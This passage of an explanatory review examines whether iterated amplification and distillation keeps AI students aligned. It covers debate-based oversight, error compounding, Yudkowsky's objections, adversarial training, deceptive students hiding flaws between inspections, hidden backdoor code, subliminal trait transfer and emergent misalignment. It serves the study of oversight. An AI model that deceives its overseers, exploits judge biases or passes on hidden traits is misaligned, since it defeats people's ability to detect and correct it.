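The rates fell further for stronger systems. Backdoor Code is closest to the plagiarism example, because whoever hides a flaw in a program knows where it is, while the overseer has to search for it. These figures show what could happen if amplification did not keep the overseer more capable than the student. They do not estimate IDA's failure rate, because IDA's overseer should be more capable overall.

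*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several other experiments, which compare a single adviser, or "consultant", with a debate between two models that argue for opposing answers. Judges are more accurate with a debate than with a consultant that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the errors human judges make with a consultant occur because it obscures the relevant evidence, which the second model in a debate has a reason to point out. Christiano had mentioned debate to Dai as a way to get hints about why an action is bad, though he doubted that hints could reveal everything a model had learned from complicated patterns in its training data.

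*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) applies debate to supplying the reward, which is the overseer's task in approval-based distillation. It cites evidence that strong language models acting as judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own outputs. A student trained on such a judge's ratings could learn to exploit these biases.

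In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models try to resolve their disagreement together, and then a judge, usually weaker than both, chooses an answer. The formal analysis assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer both models agree on. Such a judge offers little protection if the models share an error, as two copies of the same student might.

The type of judge may matter as much as the size of the gap in ability between judge and debater. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debating model the same and measured each judge's accuracy on the relevant topics beforehand. The gap was largest for the human judges and the open-source models, yet the humans corrected their judgments and the weaker models did not. This matters for IDA because a model like H′ in the 2018 experiments eventually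 does most of the human's work, and a model that predicts a person's usual decisions may not reproduce their ability to change their mind.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes relying less on the judge's impression. The user accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of accepting a false claim. This works well for the Sudoku example, where the student can supply a full solution for the overseer to check. The method is harder to apply to the picture example, because the student has no comparable way to prove that it did not copy.

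## Whether alignment survives repeated distillation

Christiano's 2017 outline claims that every model in IDA is benign. The argument is an induction that starts from a benign person, H, and makes two assumptions:

1. If a model A is benign, then so is the overseer Amplify(H, A).
2. If an overseer is benign, then so is the student that learns from it.

H trains the first student, so that student is benign by the second assumption. The overseer that H forms with copies of that student is then benign by the first assumption, and the same reasoning applies for any number of rounds. Christiano called the claim plausible, but he had not formalised it and was unsure whether anyone could.

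The second assumption can fail even if the overseer judges every action correctly, because each new student faces situations that its training did not cover. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a 2018 critique, points out that alignment is usually conditional. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. Distillation may well produce a next student that is aligned on the current student's tasks, when choosing from the policies available to the current student. But the next student will take on harder tasks and have more policies to choose from, and the induction requires it to be aligned under those conditions too.

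A reader replied that Christiano wants to pass on corrigibility, which is simpler than a full set of values. A corrigible student tries to help its users and keep them in control. A student with slightly wrong values might resist correction, but one that is slightly wrong about how to be helpful would probably still accept it. The reader added that this advantage could prove illusory on closer examination.

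### How errors multiply

Christiano noted that a student may be benign only with high probability, and that the chance of failure could grow exponentially from round to round. Some made-up numbers illustrate this. Suppose a student fails on one input in a million, and the overseer calls it 1,000 times for each answer. Suppose also that the failures are independent and that one bad call spoils the answer. The overseer then fails with probability

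1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

If the next student copies this 0.1% failure rate, the next overseer, which relies on 1,000 of that student's answers, fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After one more round, almost every answer is bad.

Christiano's first repair, reliability amplification, combines several copies of the student. The simplest version takes the majority answer of three copies. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, the majority fails with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, which is about 3ε² when ε is small. An overseer that makes 1,000 such calls then fails with probability about 3,000ε². This is smaller than ε when ε is below 1 in 3,000, and the failure rate then falls from round to round. In the example above, the overseer's failure rate would be about three in a billion. Distillation may still add new errors each time, but they no longer build up. Voting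 this way triples the number of calls. Copies rarely phrase an open-ended answer identically, so a practical version needs a different kind of vote. Christiano's code for ALBA used approval voting.

Voting helps only with failures that occur at random. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies is very unlikely to include two with that urge on the same day. But some inputs might affect every copy. If an input makes each copy fail 90% of the time, a majority vote among three copies fails 97% of the time.

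Christiano calls the second problem security amplification, which aims to make bad inputs harder to find in each round. If every round doubled the difficulty, twenty rounds would increase it about a millionfold, and in practice nobody would encounter a bad input. His candidate method, meta-execution, divides a task among many copies of the agent that each handle a small piece. He later concluded that the method could not work on its own.

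### Exact and inexact copies

An exact copy of a benign overseer would be benign on every input. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered this the most interesting part of the proposal. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he argued that this guarantee may disappear quickly when the copy is inexact, depending on how the copy differs. He would largely trust a copy that behaved just like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. But if we know only that people cannot tell the copy from a person, it could have any harmful property that people cannot detect.

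Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. A developer can easily test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but it is much harder to test whether the program also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Training against the easy test favours programs that solve the cube, whatever else they do.

Exact imitation is also hard to achieve. Yudkowsky compares it to imitating a great Go player so well that a scholar could not tell the difference, which is harder than beating that player. A system that could imitate people exactly would therefore probably be more capable than they are, and developers would already need to have aligned it.

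Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said he did not rely on it. He intended informed oversight to let the overseer recognise an action with a harmful hidden purpose, and other techniques to ensure that the student never took such an action on any input. He wrote that if either part were impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

In a later exchange, Yudkowsky predicted that networks would have "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look ordinary but make the network misbehave, like the slightly altered images that already fool image classifiers. Christiano answered that the student only has to meet an easier requirement than matching the overseer everywhere. It must never, on any input, choose actions well suited to breaking the training process, such as disabling the mechanism that would correct its mistakes. He hoped that many models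 would meet this requirement with a wide safety margin, so that training could search among them for a capable one. Developers could fix ordinary mistakes by training on the inputs that caused them.

Another participant doubted that developers could separate catastrophes from ordinary mistakes in this way. An AI that helps prevent nuclear war, for instance, makes many small decisions. If it repeats the same kind of mistake across them, the mistakes can add up to a catastrophe even though none of them looks like one.

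Yudkowsky also had a more general reason for doubt. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, but it produced people with hundreds of other goals. Christiano found this analogy weak because nothing in evolution was aimed at preventing the mismatch. A developer can train the student on situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, or where nobody seems to be watching. He thought people could probably breed a docile species even with simple methods.

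### Searching for rare failures

Christiano proposed three ways to train a student that never fails catastrophically.

The first is adversarial training, in which another system searches for inputs that would cause a catastrophic failure, and the student trains on the ones it finds. However, the search may miss inputs that come up in the real world. Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. At that rate, a year of searching finds about two dozen failures, and a second year finds only one more.

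The second is verification, which means looking for a mathematical proof that no input causes such a failure. Nobody can write down exactly what counts as a catastrophe, so Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition. One commenter objected that verification methods usually assume the definition is quick to consult, while an overseer is slow. Christiano thought the extra work might be modest if a model could easily satisfy the property.

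The third is transparency, which means looking at how the student reaches its decisions. In Christiano's example, aliens breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans cooperate in every test, but the aliens could look inside their heads and see that they do so only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave differently if they saw a chance to escape. A student needs intelligence to cause deliberate harm, and it develops intelligence only in the parts of the network that it uses in training. Christiano therefore hoped that signs of the danger would be visible when the student runs on training data. But if developers repeatedly train away the failures they can see, hidden ones may remain.

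All three techniques need an overseer that can recognise a dangerous student. A reader pointed out that an overseer could be good at this on average and still miss the danger in the one student it has to check. Christiano replied that checking the current student would make up about half of the tasks the overseer's model trains on, so consistent failure at it would mean poor average performance.

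Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, analyses when these checks should happen. He distinguishes outer alignment, whether the training objective is a good one, from inner alignment, whether the trained model pursues that objective. The danger is that a student will do well in training but, as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes, behave unacceptably on some input during deployment.

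If the overseer inspects the student only occasionally, the student could become deceptive between inspections and hide this at the next one. The overseer is at least as strong as the systems the student learned to imitate, but the student may become stronger than those systems by finding a more compact way to do what they do. Hubinger thinks it must do so to be affordable to train.

The alternative is relaxed adversarial training, which trains the student both to imitate the overseer and to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. This might steer the student away from deception before it begins, but it might also teach the student merely to look safe. Hubinger suggests that the overseer check for something simpler than honesty, such as myopia. A myopic student chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the overseer's answer, rather than by the answer's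 consequences, so it has no reason to deceive anyone.

Hubinger also considers approval riskier than imitation, because it directly rewards the student for fooling the person inside the overseer. But a student that learns to give the person more helpful information could improve the oversight. Christiano and Ought switched from imitation to approval, which solves the block-tower problem but, by Hubinger's analysis, may make inner alignment harder.

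Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried adversarial training on a language task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). One model suggested continuations of a text, and a classifier was meant to filter out any in which somebody was injured. People used a tool to help them find injuries that the classifier missed, and Redwood then trained the classifier on those examples. This roughly doubled the time people needed to find another failure. One reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and the made-up example above shows why. If the first student failed on one input in two million, half as often as before, the second overseer would still fail about 39% of the time.

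### Whether safe training can compete

A student that passes these checks may be less capable than one trained without them. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* called making the distill step safe the hardest part of the approach. The commenter expected people who searched freely among all possible models to find more capable ones than people who needed a model they could trust.

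The reader also forecast how long it would take to build an aligned system with general human abilities using IDA, compared with the X years OpenAI would need to build a system with those abilities as fast as possible. The reader gave a 3% chance that it would take at most 1.1X years, 5% for 2X, 30% for 10X and 60% for 100X. These estimates assumed that distillation used only supervised learning and whatever made it safe. The reader knew of no strong evidence either way.

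Christiano was more optimistic. In 2017 he put the chance that his basic strategy would eventually produce benign, state-of-the-art systems at "perhaps as high as 50%". But he told Yudkowsky that an approach with even a tenfold slowdown would be "almost totally doomed". They disagree about how much capability developers lose by requiring safety. If the easier property holds for a large share of capable models, developers lose little by considering only those models. Nobody has measured this share for the kind of models IDA would produce.

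### What students inherit from their teachers

The induction also assumes that a student learns only what its training data appears to teach. Cloud and colleagues found an exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up, in which a teacher model is instructed to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and then continues sequences of numbers. A student trained only on these numbers sometimes acquires the obsession, even though the data never mentions cats. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

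*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments worked only if teacher and student shared a base model or behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough imitation step on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait.

The reasoning, in simplified form, starts with a, the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. On an input x, the outputs of teacher and student differ by about J(x)a, where J(x) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)a. The part of this movement that points along a is proportional to |J(x)a|², which is never negative. This holds whatever the subject of x, but it requires J(x)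 to be the same for both models, which is why they need a shared starting point.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a teacher and student must have in common for subliminal learning to occur. They compared students whose teachers had a favourite animal with control students whose teachers had none. The table gives the share of students that favoured their teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much more likely these students were to name it.

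| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order (Pythia) | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin is therefore unnecessary but makes the effect much stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student, which named the cat in 2.0% of answers before training and 1.2% after. Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Tang and colleagues observed it without LoRA in a small model. They also observed it in on-policy distillation, the method Lu describes.

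Vo and colleagues repeated the process ten times, which makes their experiment the closest to IDA's chain of students. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on its number sequences, with each student teaching the next. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 attempts. Without the standard instructions used in training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait on every question. Vo and colleagues had chosen two of the three teachers because their data passed the filter well, so other teachers might pass on less of the trait.

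The trait faded in these chains, and other evidence suggests that this is typical. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or misalignment and repeatedly trained new models on the outputs. Here the outputs could express the trait openly. The trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with generated documents. It grew reliably when the researchers kept training a single model to prefer its own recent outputs over the original model's, but this growth mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model.

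Nobody has run these tests on IDA, so their implications for it are inferred. IDA's overseer contains copies of the previous student, which will often share a base model with the next one. If developers start each student from a fresh copy of that base, an unwanted trait could still pass through answers that look harmless to the overseer. If they keep training a single student instead, the trait is already in its weights, and the setup is closer to the one in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow. The effect should be weaker because the person in the overseer writes the final answers. A predictor like H′ would offer less protection if developers built it from the same base model.

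### Narrow training with broad effects

Errors in the training signal can also affect behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course.

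Later work has found the effect in many models but disagrees about how stable it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that the apparent cure was largely due to a difference in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The security-course explanation gave no protection in Nadaf's own 14-billion-parameter model, which gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time with the explanation and 1.8 to 5.2% without it.

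For IDA, this suggests that the error calculation above may be too optimistic, because it assumes each failure is independent and affects only one answer. An overseer that regularly approved insecure code could make its student worse at many other tasks, including helping to judge the next student. The effect might be weaker if the student could tell that the overseer had made an honest mistake, but the results on the security-course explanation conflict, so this is uncertain.

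Nadaf also tested ways to prevent the effect, and the results are relevant to Hubinger's question about timing. Blocking a set of internal directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Three attempts to edit the weights after training did not remove the tendency. But blocking these directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which is the kind of drawback that critics of safe distillation expect.
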